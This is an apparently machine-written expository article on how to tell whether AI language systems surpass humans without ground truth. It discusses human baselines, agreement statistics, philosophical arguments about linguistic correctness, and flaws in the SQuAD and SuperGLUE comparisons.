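# Judging when AI systems exceed human performance on language tasks without ground truth

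## What "superhuman" can mean when people set the standard

In artificial intelligence research, a superhuman system is one that performs a task better than people do. Chess is the standard example. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and today's best programs are far stronger than any human player. We can know this without judging the quality of their moves, because the rules of chess determine who has won.

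Developers and researchers now also use "superhuman" for systems that translate, write essays and explain things, where no rules determine which result is better. If a language model and a journalist each write an essay on the same subject, someone has to read both and decide. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) notes that the meaning of "superhuman" is not always clear outside zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The paper's formal definition relies on human experts, who must judge that the system's play is at least average. In language tasks, people are both the competitors and the judges, and it is not obvious how a judge would recognise work that is better than any person's.

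### Three kinds of task

The difficulty varies with the kind of answer that a task has.

A *checkable task* has a correct answer that people can confirm, even if they could not have found it. Mathematics is the clearest case. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim expects that people will probably notice when AI surpasses them in mathematics, for instance when a system rigorously proves things that they cannot.

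A *hidden-answer task* also has a correct answer, but nobody has recorded it or nobody can easily check it. Medical diagnosis is one example. Suppose a system detects a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see one. The patient's later illness would show that the system was right, but only if somebody went back to check. Until then, as Manheim points out, the finding counts as an error and lowers the system's score. Forecasts are also hidden-answer tasks, and so is the task in *SciPredict* (2026), where language models and human scientists predict the results of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics. Advice on treatment is even harder to check, because a patient who takes one medicine never finds out what the other would have done.

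A *judgement task* has no answer beyond what people accept. A sentence is grammatical English if speakers of English accept it, and a paragraph is clear if its readers find it clear. People who build tests still need one label for each item. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) describes the usual method, in which several workers label the item, they disagree, and the majority's choice becomes the correct answer. The paper gives the example of sorting photographs by race, where the workers' own backgrounds influence what they see. It contrasts this with AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and whose developers trained it on structures that more than 50,000 biologists had contributed to a public database since 1971. Accuracy is calculated the same way whether the labels come from workers' votes or laboratory findings.

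One chatbot answer can contain all three kinds. Suppose the owner of a limping dog writes that the dog weighs 14 kilograms and that the vet prescribed 10 milligrams of a painkiller per kilogram. She asks how much to give and whether to worry. The chatbot calmly replies that the dose is 140 milligrams and that the limp probably comes from a sprain, which should heal within ten days. Anyone can check the multiplication. Whether the dog has a sprain is a matter of fact, but finding out requires an examination, and only time will test the forecast. Whether the reply is clear and its calm tone is right depends on the owner. Calling the reply "better than a vet's" makes at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

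### The terms of evaluation

*Ground truth* is the correct answer to a test item, established independently of the system under test. An *answer key* is the set of recorded answers used to score the test, and it may contain errors. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) documents such errors in SuperGLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests. For a question about what changes the motion of a moving object, the key lists "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so a system has to contradict itself to get full marks.

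For tasks with many good answers, such as translation, evaluators often compare outputs with a human-written *reference*. A *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on the same task. *Human parity* means no measurable difference between a system and a stated human baseline. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) counts a system as reaching parity if human quality scores for its translations show no statistically significant difference from the scores for human translations of the same test set. The paper notes that parity does not mean that the system outperforms people or that its translations are free of errors, and that it holds only for one particular set of human translations. Under this definition, a system can also reach parity more easily on a small test set than on a large one, because a real difference is less likely to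 be statistically significant in a small sample.

*Inter-annotator agreement* is how often people who judge the same item give the same judgement. A raw percentage exaggerates it, because two people who tick boxes at random will sometimes tick the same one. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which the two people agreed and p_e is the share on which chance alone would make them agree. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 is no better than chance.

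A test is *saturated* when it no longer separates strong systems because nearly all of them score near the top. This is different from systems reaching the human baseline. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* gives the example of optimisation problems, such as making a numerical program run faster, where a system can pass the human baseline and still have plenty of room to improve. An exam on which both the best students and the best systems get full marks is saturated, so it can't show which of them is better.

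### Better than whom?

The meaning of "superhuman" depends on which humans a system is compared with, and the literature uses very different comparisons. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human breadth. Manheim reserves "superhuman" for systems far better than the top humans. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines a series of levels that starts at the unskilled person, rises through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and keeps "superhuman" for systems that outperform everyone. The percentiles count only people who have the skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with literate, fluent adults. The paper placed the chess program Stockfish at the superhuman level and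 grammar checkers such as Grammarly two levels below, at the 90th percentile.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the highest bar in *From AGI to ASI*. They define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They also call current models "already superhuman in many respects", so "superhuman" must refer to a lower bar there. They raise the question "compared to which humans?" but leave the detailed answer to others.

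At least five human standards are in use: an average crowd worker (someone who does small paid tasks online), a professional, the best professional, a panel, and everyone's knowledge pooled. A label can make it unclear which one is meant. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), recent studies use "superforecaster-level" for the combined predictions of several expert forecasters, although the term sounds like it describes one gifted person.

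An experiment on the pronoun "they" shows how much the choice matters. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people and more than 40 configurations of language models to decide whether a form of "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, a generic person (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one specific individual. In one practice comment, the writer complains about no longer getting answers from "their" personal email, despite seeing "them" post on social media. The comment alone could be about a band or a single person, but the writer had mentioned "an artist" earlier in the thread, so the answer is one individual.

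The best model, Kimi K3 with a web search tool, agreed with the answer key on 94.5% of the comments. Whether that is superhuman depends on which row of the table it is compared with.

| Human comparison in Hartmann's experiment | Accuracy | Kimi K3's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who claimed expertise in English | 68.5% | 26.0 |
| Crowd workers who claimed none | 69.0% | 25.5 |
| The better half of the participants who passed an attention check | 78.5% | 16.0 |
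| Local students with good results in linguistics | 80.8% | 13.7 |
| Majority vote of the students and self-described experts | 86.2% | 8.3 |
| The best single person | 95.7% | −1.2 |

These results support both the claim that AI beats people by 26 points and the claim that a student still beats AI. The last row needs some care because each person labelled only 48 comments. One comment is therefore worth about two points, more than the whole gap, and the best score from 73 short tests is usually partly due to luck. However, when Hartmann scored the models on only the comments this student had labelled, the best model reached 89.9%, so the student's lead grew.

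The table has no row for professionals, but the experiment allows a rough estimate. Hartmann made the answer key and measured agreement with a colleague who has expertise in linguistics, which gave a kappa of 0.83. If the three categories are equally common, chance produces agreement on a third of the items, and a kappa of 0.83 corresponds to agreement on about 89% of them. By this estimate, Kimi K3 matched Hartmann's labels more often than the colleague did. The model may simply have followed Hartmann's written instructions more closely, rather than understanding "they" better than linguists do. Under those instructions, "everyone" and "no one" counted as plural. Many participants lost marks for answering "generic", and their comments led Hartmann to revise the scheme. Accepting "generic" on those three items would have raised the selected group's score only from 78.5% to 79.7%, which would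 not have changed the ranking.

If the standard is instead everyone's pooled knowledge, any system can at best match it, because "everyone" includes the person who wrote the comment and knows who "they" were.

Professionals also set a less reliable standard for prose than for chess. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that expert judgement differs in kind from a crowd worker's. It draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is valid where the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback, and on James Shanteau, who found expertise strongest in tasks with verifiable standards. But these findings also suggest that some experts deserve more trust than others. A chess player learns within hours whether a plan worked, while an editor who cuts a paragraph hardly ever learns whether readers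 would have preferred to keep it.

Naming the human comparison group still leaves the conditions of the comparison unspecified. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats cost as separate from strength. It gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% and the average crowd worker about 64%. The model's answers cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person would charge about $5. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists what a developer should disclose about a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, and what resources they had during the test. *SciPredict*, for example, reports that 74.4% of its baseline group held doctorates and 17.9% held master's degrees, and that the organisers matched each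 person's field to the questions, so readers can at least tell which humans a model has beaten.

### Four views and three signs

There are four competing views on whether anyone could recognise a system that handles language better than people do. The first is that when people's judgement is the standard, no score can mean more than agreement with people. Cunningham (2023) argues instead, in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, that a system can surpass people by their own standard, for instance because individual answers contain random error and because people know more than they can state. Declerck and colleagues hold that reported superhuman results come from weak comparisons, with flawed answer keys and poorly paid or poorly trained participants. Manheim holds that human judges cannot measure far above their own level, so a system might surpass them without anyone being able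 to show it. The last two views are compatible, since present claims may be inflated and later, better-founded ones may be impossible to confirm.

People who think that language models are already superhuman tend to cite their error-free grammar, the quality of their reasoning, and the breadth of their factual knowledge. Grammar is largely a matter of judgement, and it leaves models little room to exceed people, since a good proofreader can also produce a page without errors. Some reasoning, such as a proof, can be checked by others, but only experts can assess legal or medical arguments, and experts differ. Most facts can be checked one at a time, and factual knowledge provides the strongest case that models exceed any single person. Genewein and colleagues say that today's systems have already demonstrated memorisation of large parts of the internet, and no individual has read that much.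 But the people who wrote those pages knew what was on them, so a system that knows more than each of them may still know less than all of them together.

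## Whether a machine can beat people by their own standard

The word "nice" once meant foolish and now means pleasant. The meaning changed because English speakers gradually came to use the word differently, not because anyone discovered that the old meaning was mistaken. A language model that used "nice" to mean foolish today would be making an error, because a meaning is correct only if speakers use the word that way. This is the basic case for the view that human agreement limits how well a machine can perform. If speakers' usage and judgement make language correct, then a system that departs from them is wrong, and the best it can do is match them.

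### Correctness as shared practice

The best-known philosophical argument on this subject is in Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains with a sum. A woman who has never dealt with numbers above 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a rule that gives the same results as addition for small numbers and 5 for everything else. The idea is absurd, but every sum she has done fits both rules, so her past answers can't show which one she was following. Kripke looks for another fact that would settle it, such as her habits or a mental image, and finds none. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic concludes that nothing about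 a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life fixes what her words mean or when she uses them correctly.

Kripke's solution is to look at other speakers. On a common reading, someone follows the rule for "plus" as long as her answers agree with other people's, and a mistake is an answer that differs from theirs. The same applies to a word like "blue". If this is right, no person or machine can use "blue" better than English speakers in general do.

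Cunningham, who argues that machines can beat the people they imitate, accepts this point for the meaning of sentences. In his view, a sentence means whatever the average person believes it means. When a system scores above people on a comprehension test, he attributes the result either to the system's more consistent answers or to a test that compares amateurs with an answer key written by experts.

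Translation adds another difficulty, because two correct translations may be hard to compare. In 2019 the organisers of an annual machine translation contest reported that a Facebook system had achieved "super-human" performance in translating from English to German. Poibeau (2022), in *On “Human Parity” and “Super Human Performance” in Machine Translation Evaluation*, objects to the term itself. He points out that a match in the board game Go has a clear winner, while in translation there is nothing to win and no unique solution.

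Poibeau also finds "human parity" misleading. Most claims of parity are based on translations of short news reports, which translate well word for word. When the 2019 contest tested systems on formal agreements, even very good ones produced practically useless translations, because they didn't handle each document's special terms consistently. Human translators also relate the parts of a text to each other and the text to the world, which Poibeau thought machines couldn't do. That judgement is now dated, because he was writing about systems that mostly translated one sentence at a time, and current language models can answer questions about the subject of a whole document.

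Poibeau's point that translation has no uniquely best solution holds up better, but it doesn't show that translations can't be ranked. There is no uniquely best way to give directions to the station either, yet some directions get people there and others don't. Poibeau himself ranks translations when he calls the machines' output accurate but too literal and says that they are far from human parity. If there is a standard by which machines translate worse than people, a machine could in principle do better than people by that standard.

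### Competence and performance

The idea that correctness is shared practice also has trouble explaining ordinary mistakes. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, argues that matching other people's answers does not make an answer correct. A teacher might decide whether Jones understands addition by checking his answers against her own. If she finds that she made a slip, she won't count the difference against him. She wants to know whether Jones usually gives the sum, and she used her own answers only as a guide to that.

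Kripke makes a related distinction between what a person *will* answer and what she *should* answer. He lists calculation errors and limited mental capacity among the reasons the two can differ.

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar distinction for grammar between *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of her language, and *performance*, her actual use of it. Performance also depends on memory, attention and haste. Someone in a hurry may write "The key to the cabinets are on the table" because "cabinets" is the noun nearest the verb. When she rereads the sentence, she changes "are" to "is" because she already knew the rule and the first version was wrong by her own standard.

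Limited memory causes a different kind of failure. "The mouse that the cat bit escaped" is easy to understand. Adding a clause about the cat by the same rule gives "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit escaped", and most readers lose track before the end. On Chomsky's account the sentence is still grammatical English, and the readers have run out of memory. Cunningham gives a more extreme example, a sentence made up only of the word "buffalo", which can be a city, an animal or a verb meaning to bully. The sentence has a clear meaning under the normal rules of English, but arguably no one would find it without a hint. He doubts that such cases matter much in practice.

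The distinction means that a machine could beat people by their own standard. A system that never made slips and could follow clauses nested three deep would do better than people at something they already accept as correct.

### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Language models learn largely by predicting text that people wrote. Cunningham describes five mechanisms by which the models could still do better than those people.

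The simplest is the removal of noise. Suppose that five people judge whether sentences contain a mistake. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right whenever all five, exactly four or exactly three of them are right, and the probability of this is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942.

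A system that learns to give the majority's answer is therefore right 94.2% of the time, more often than any of the people it learned from.

Whether this makes the system superhuman depends on which of Cunningham's four grades is meant. Each grade compares the system's average error with a different human error, and the five judges show how far apart the grades are.

| Grade | The system must do at least as well as | Score to match in the example |
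|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average judge | 80% |
| Medium | The judges' combined answer | 94.2% |
| Strong | The best single judge | 80% |
| Super-strong | The best judge for each question, who may be a different person every time | 99.97% |

The last figure is the probability that at least one of the five is right. A system that copies the majority passes the first three grades and fails the fourth. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily produce the first three. His concession about the meaning of sentences applies only to the super-strong grade, so he disagrees less than it first appears with people who think agreement sets the limit.

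The gain from a majority vote shrinks when judges make the same errors. Suppose that every judge gets the same 10% of sentences wrong, that their other errors are independent, and that each judge is right 80% of the time overall. The majority of five is then right 89.0% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 90%. If the judges share all of their errors, the gain disappears and the majority scores 80%, the same as each judge. The majority can also do worse than its members. If each judge is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five is right 31.7% of the time.

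*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the argument from noise with an example from 1906, when Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox at a fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The essay concludes that a language model's ceiling is the wisdom of the crowd rather than that of its individual members. One reader replied that this shows only that such a gain is possible, because people's errors might come mostly from shared bias rather than noise.

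Another problem is specific to writing. The essay counts any difference between the most likely next word and the writer's choice as noise, but another reader suggested that it might sometimes be creativity. The median of 787 guesses is a very good guess, but an essay that always continued in the most predictable way would probably be dull. Removing noise makes more sense for spelling, agreement and comma placement, where a departure from the norm is usually a slip, than for style.

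The second mechanism is specialisation. People mostly write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, whereas no one person is an expert in every subject. But the model will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer, and it will do badly on subjects where most of the writing comes from people who know little about them.

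The third is interpolation, or filling the gaps between what different people know. A puzzle adapted from Cunningham's model illustrates this with three unknown numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Ann has learned that *a* + *b* + *c* = 12 and *a* − *b* + *c* = 4, so she knows that *b* is 4. Ben has learned that *a* + *b* + *c* = 12 and *a* + *b* − *c* = 6, so he knows that *c* is 3. Neither can work out *a* − *b* − *c*, but a system that has seen both their answers can work out that *a* is 5 and so *a* − *b* − *c* is −2.

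In language, the equivalent would be translating between two languages when nobody speaks both of them. Cunningham thinks this is possible in principle but knew of no confirmed case. He also suggests that arguably nobody can write a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular episode of a television show, which language models do easily. A good parodist might be able to write one, though, given a few hours.

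The fourth mechanism is better priors, meaning better assumptions about what kinds of pattern to expect. Suppose a model learns from centuries of astronomical records and picks up a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. It might answer the question "Where will Venus be on June 16?" as a person would, but give the true position when asked to complete the sentence "On June 16 Venus was observed to be". Cunningham had no clear example of a language model doing this. Better priors also help less with language than with planets, because a pattern in the sky is real even if no one knows about it, while a pattern that speakers neither follow nor would accept isn't part of their language.

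The last mechanism, tacit knowledge, is the most important for writing. People can often recognise a good paragraph without being able to write one. A model that learns to predict which paragraphs they prefer can search through many candidates for one they will like. Cunningham cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. The raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the comparison may have been unfair, because the raters had explicit criteria and it was unclear whether the human writers had any incentive to meet them.

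This mechanism works even if human judgement is the only standard for a good summary. The machine still writes summaries that people judge to be better than their own. Agreement sets a limit on judging, which applies to writing only if people can write as well as they can judge.

Imitation can also make a system worse than the people it learned from. This can happen when people write down only part of what they know, or when they write about things they don't know and their guesses dilute the experts' answers. In Cunningham's model, when two people with different subjects both answer every possible question, the system learns the average of their beliefs and does worse than each person on that person's subject. He suggests that something similar could happen when a developer trains a model on answers from paid workers who aren't experts.

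### The human ceiling

The majority judgement can also serve to measure how well people do when there is no answer key. The *human ceiling* is a person's score against other people's judgements. It is usually calculated by leaving out one judge at a time, comparing that judge's answers with the majority of the others, and averaging the results. If the others are tied, the judge gets half a point.

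For the five independent judges above, this gives about 74%, which is lower than their true accuracy of 80% because the votes they are scored against also contain errors. A system that was always right would score about 90% on the same measure. So the "ceiling" applies to people, and a system can score above it by agreeing with the group more often than a typical member does.

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a human ceiling of 0.741 for graphic design, which is close to the 74% above only by coincidence. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compared images that four AI systems had made from the same instructions, using nine criteria such as colour harmony and typography. The ceiling ranged from 0.723 for colour harmony to 0.767 for whether the image showed the requested text correctly.

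However, the formula behind these figures gives higher scores than the method described above. It uses the share of the five votes that went to the winning image, so each designer's own vote helps decide the majority she is compared with. Five people tossing coins would score 0.69 this way. Zhu and colleagues also report how the votes split: 17.3% were unanimous, 36.1% were four to one and 46.6% were three to two. If each designer is compared only with the other four, these splits give a ceiling of about 0.60, and coin-tossers would score 0.50.

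The choice of formula changes how well the machines appear to perform. A small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' choices had an accuracy of 0.611, well below 0.741 but roughly level with 0.60. The second comparison is only approximate because a vote among four designers can end in a tie.

A low ceiling could mean that the designers share a taste but apply it unreliably, or that they split into factions with opposite tastes. If they are split, the majority's choice may not reflect anyone's standard, and there is no noise to remove. To tell these apart, Zhu and colleagues looked for cycles, in which the majority prefers image A to B, B to C, and C to A. Factions should produce more cycles than random voting, and a shared taste should produce fewer. None of the nine criteria had more cycles than random voting would give, and four had significantly fewer. Zhu and colleagues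 conclude that the designers had a weak shared order of preference with individual noise. If so, a system could in principle apply the designers' common taste more reliably than they do. The same test would work for essays or translations, and would be worth running before treating a majority vote on prose as the correct answer.

### Predicting the next word

Models clearly beat people at one language task, next-token prediction, which is the task developers train them on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to read random passages from the web and guess what came next, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole word and sometimes only part of one. After each guess, a website showed the reader the right answer.

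The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same material. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which is less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, did better than every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people each made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap came from the models' fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which the participants had not studied. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, though the models still did better. They could not tell how much of the reduction came from removing unfamiliar tokens, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models tend to know better than people do.

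A second experiment measured *perplexity*, which is closer to what models are trained to minimise. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its perplexity is low if it gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next in the text. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. People can't give a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so the researchers showed them two tokens, one from the original text and one generated by a model, and asked how likely it was that the first was the original. They used the answers to estimate human perplexity, which was higher than that of GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters.

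This result is weaker than the first. The participants had only eleven probabilities to choose from, between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Shlegeris and colleagues say the high perplexity probably reflects people's difficulty giving accurate probabilities as well as their knowledge of language.

One objection is that predicting text isn't what people mean by being good at language. Shlegeris and colleagues themselves note that people write more coherent text than GPT-2, even though GPT-2 is better at predicting the next token. To predict how a stranger will finish the sentence "My favourite city is", a model has to give sensible probabilities to Paris, Tokyo and hundreds of other places, whereas a writer only has to name one city and then say something interesting about it.

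The experiment also shows why it matters whose text is being predicted. Each participant had to predict text by thousands of other writers, which gives an advantage to a model trained on a great deal of web text. If the task were to write what one novelist would write next, by definition no model could do better than that novelist.

GPT-2 is a problem for the simplest version of the idea that usage sets the standard. If good language were just whatever people tend to write, the best predictor of their writing should also have been the best writer, and GPT-2 plainly wasn't. A defender of the idea can reply that the standard is how people judge a text, rather than how often they use the words in it. But a writer may later reject what she wrote, so this reply brings back the gap between what people do and what they accept as correct.

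### Usage or reflection

Both sides agree that people set the standard, but they disagree about whether that standard is what people actually say and accept or what they would endorse on reflection. On the first view, a system can be more consistent than any individual speaker, but it can't be right when the whole community disagrees with it. On the second, it can also be right where nearly everyone is wrong, as long as they would correct themselves after reconsidering.

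In 1979, the psychologists Peter Wason and Shuli Reich studied the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to ignore." Nearly everyone takes it to mean that even a trivial head injury needs attention. But "No missile is too small to ban" means that we should ban all missiles, however small. By the same pattern, the first sentence means that we should ignore all head injuries, however trivial. A system that reads it this way disagrees with almost every English speaker, but many of them would agree with the system after seeing the sentence about missiles. A doctor who wants to know how patients will understand a leaflet still needs the usual reading.

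Companies that moderate online content face the same choice. According to Cunningham, they usually define the right decision as either the majority vote of paid raters or the considered judgement of a senior employee. Suppose most raters mark a joke as abuse, but the senior employee reads the whole conversation and allows it. A system that allows the joke is wrong by the majority vote but better than most of the raters by the senior employee's judgement.

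Reflection seems the better standard for judging whether a system has surpassed people, since it allows for mistakes that everyone makes, but it is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that facts about what people would do don't by themselves seem to settle what they ought to do. What people would say on reflection also means what they would say with more time, memory or information than they usually have. Boghossian points out that only some of these improvements are legitimate. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that doesn't show that tortoises are able to overtake hares. He adds that there is no systematic account of which improvements we may allow.

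Even on small questions of usage, a person's own standard can change with reflection, which makes it difficult to judge a system by that standard. Someone who writes "ten items or less" may change it to "fewer" when a friend tells her the rule. She may change it back when she learns that the rule goes back to Robert Baker, who in 1770 offered it as his own preference. If a system had written "fewer", it would have been correcting her by the standard she held after the first change, but making a pedantic error by the one she held after the second.

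## The case that superhuman scores come from weak comparisons

Even if machines can in principle beat people by people's own standard, claims that a particular machine has done so need evidence. From about 2018 to 2022, the usual evidence was a leaderboard, a public table that ranks systems by their scores on a test and includes a human score. Researchers often called a system superhuman once it beat the human score. Declerck and colleagues argue that such claims had no adequate basis, partly because the human scores were poor estimates of what people can do. They note that Deep Blue played Kasparov and IBM's quiz program Watson played two *Jeopardy!* champions, while language systems were compared with a vague "human baseline". They looked most closely at two tests of English, SQuAD and SuperGLUE.

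### What the tests asked and who took them

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tests reading with more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. The reader has to pick out the segment of the article that answers each question. One score, *exact match*, is the percentage of answers that are identical to one in the key. The other, *F1*, gives partial credit for shared words. A reader who picks "1905" where the key has "in 1905" gets nothing for exact match and 67% for F1.

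To get a human score, the researchers collected at least three workers' answers to each question and marked one worker's answer against the others'. They paid $9 an hour and advised workers to spend two minutes on every five questions. A second version, SQuAD 2.0, added questions that the passage doesn't answer, which the reader has to mark as unanswerable. For this version, *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) based the human score on the majority vote of an average of 4.8 workers, who earned $10.50 an hour and had a minute per question. According to the AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, a system first passed the human score in September 2018 on the original test and in March 2019 on SQuAD 2.0.

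SuperGLUE covers more kinds of tasks. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built it to replace GLUE, an earlier collection on which the best system had already outscored people, 88.4 to 87.1. They chose eight tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but systems of the time could not. The overall score is the plain average of the eight task scores.

Wang and colleagues made the human baselines for four of the tasks. They hired crowd workers at about $23.75 an hour and let them practise on up to 30 examples with the answers. Only workers who scored at or above the median went on to the test, where five people answered each item and the majority's choice counted. For the other four tasks, they took human scores from earlier papers that had used other methods. ReCoRD's creators paid 2,257 crowd workers an average of $3.60 an hour. The MultiRC score came from four native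 speakers, whose pay its creators didn't report.

In 2019 the best system that Wang and colleagues tested scored nearly 20 points below people, and they expected the gap to be hard to close, but it closed in about a year and a half. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported that Microsoft's model scored 89.9 in December 2020, against 89.8 for people. An ensemble, which combines the answers of several trained versions of the model, had reached 90.3 by January 6, 2021. The table gives the ensemble's results. Where a task has two metrics, the table shows their average, as SuperGLUE does.

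| Task | What the reader decides | Test items that people answered | People | DeBERTa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Whether the answer to a question about a passage is yes or no | 100 of 3,245 | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| CommitmentBank | Whether a speaker believes a statement | 100 of 250 | 97.4 | 96.7 | −0.7 |
| COPA | Which of two events is the likelier cause or effect | 100 of 500 | 100.0 | 98.4 | −1.6 |
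| MultiRC | Which of several answers about a paragraph are true | 166 of 166 | 66.9 | 76.0 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD | Which name is missing from a sentence about a news article | 10,000 of 10,000 | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 500 of 3,000 | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two contexts | 300 of 1,400 | 80.0 | 77.5 | −2.5 |
| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 146 of 146 | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
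| Average | | | 89.8 | 90.3 | +0.5 |

People were still ahead on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa's overall lead depends on MultiRC, and without that task people lead 93.1 to 92.3. MultiRC is also the task whose answer key contradicts itself about the mass of an object. Pengcheng He and colleagues called the result a milestone, but added that the model was "by no means" at human-level language understanding.

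### Problems with the human scores

BoolQ shows the effect of a small sample. Its questions come from Google users, and each has a Wikipedia passage to go with it. One asks whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product, and the passage explains that Coca-Cola bottles it. By the time Declerck and colleagues wrote, the best system scored 92.4 on BoolQ and people still had their 89.0 from 2019. But the workers had answered only 100 of the 3,245 test questions, about 3%. The usual 95% margin of error for such a score is

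1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) = 0.061,

so the workers' score on the full test could plausibly have been anywhere from 83 to 95. The system's 92.4 lies within that range. If the workers had answered every question, the margin would have been about 1.1 points and a gap of 3.4 points would have been clear.

A small random sample can make the human score too high or too low, though Declerck and colleagues list the small samples among the factors that favour machines. On COPA, the workers got all 100 of their questions right. A group with a true accuracy of 97% would do that about 5% of the time, so the perfect human score may be slightly too high.

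The method of combining people's answers matters more. On most SuperGLUE tasks the human score is a majority vote of five people, which is harder to beat than a single person. On WiC it is the average of individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%. A majority vote among those people would probably have scored higher, although not by much if they tended to make the same mistakes. Systems were therefore probably further behind than they looked, but this didn't produce a false claim of superhuman performance, because the best system on the leaderboard scored only 77.7.

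On the original SQuAD, the human score varies by about ten points depending on how it is measured. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave an F1 of 86.8 in their 2016 abstract, and *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives 91.2. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, reports 80.7 from its own measurement and 90.5 from SQuAD's authors. The best published system at the time scored 77.8, about three points behind people by NewsQA's measurement and about thirteen by that of SQuAD's authors. *Know What You Don't Know* acknowledges that the original human score was probably too low because it came from one person's answers.

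The evidence about pay is weaker. Declerck and colleagues suggest that paying workers $3.60 an hour may help explain why systems beat people on ReCoRD. But nobody seems to have repeated the task for higher pay, and systems also beat the BoolQ workers, who earned over six times as much.

Differences in training measurably affected the comparison between models and people. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, produced the human baseline for GLUE, and SuperGLUE took its human RTE score from them. Their crowd workers saw 20 practice examples for each task. One task was to decide whether two questions on Quora meant the same thing, and the researchers found it hard to write short instructions that matched the answer key. Google's language model BERT trained on 364,000 examples and scored 72.1 on F1, while the workers scored 59.5. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 1,000 examples,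 it scored 55.8. The original result does show that BERT could label Quora's question pairs better than a newcomer could, but much of its advantage came from learning how Quora applied the labels rather than from understanding the questions better.

The human score also depended on who was tested. On a GLUE task about whether sentences are grammatical, linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study, while Nangia and Bowman's crowd workers scored 66.4. The best system at the time scored 65.4, one point below the crowd workers and nearly six below the students.

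### Faulty keys and hidden cues

According to a passage in MultiRC, the psychologist Albert Bandura was born on December 4, 1925, and won the Grawemeyer Award at the age of 82. The passage also mentions a survey from 2002. The question is what year he won the award, and the options are 2000, 2002, 2007 and 2010. The answer key marks both 2002 and 2007 as true, but 2002 is wrong because Bandura was 76 for most of that year. A person who marks only 2007 loses a point on 2002 and gets no credit on exact match, which requires every answer to match the key.

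Declerck and colleagues add 82 to 1925 and accept 2007 as the answer. But Bandura was 82 from December 4, 2007 to December 3, 2008, so 2008 is the more likely year, and it isn't among the options. A very careful reader might reject all four answers and score even lower.

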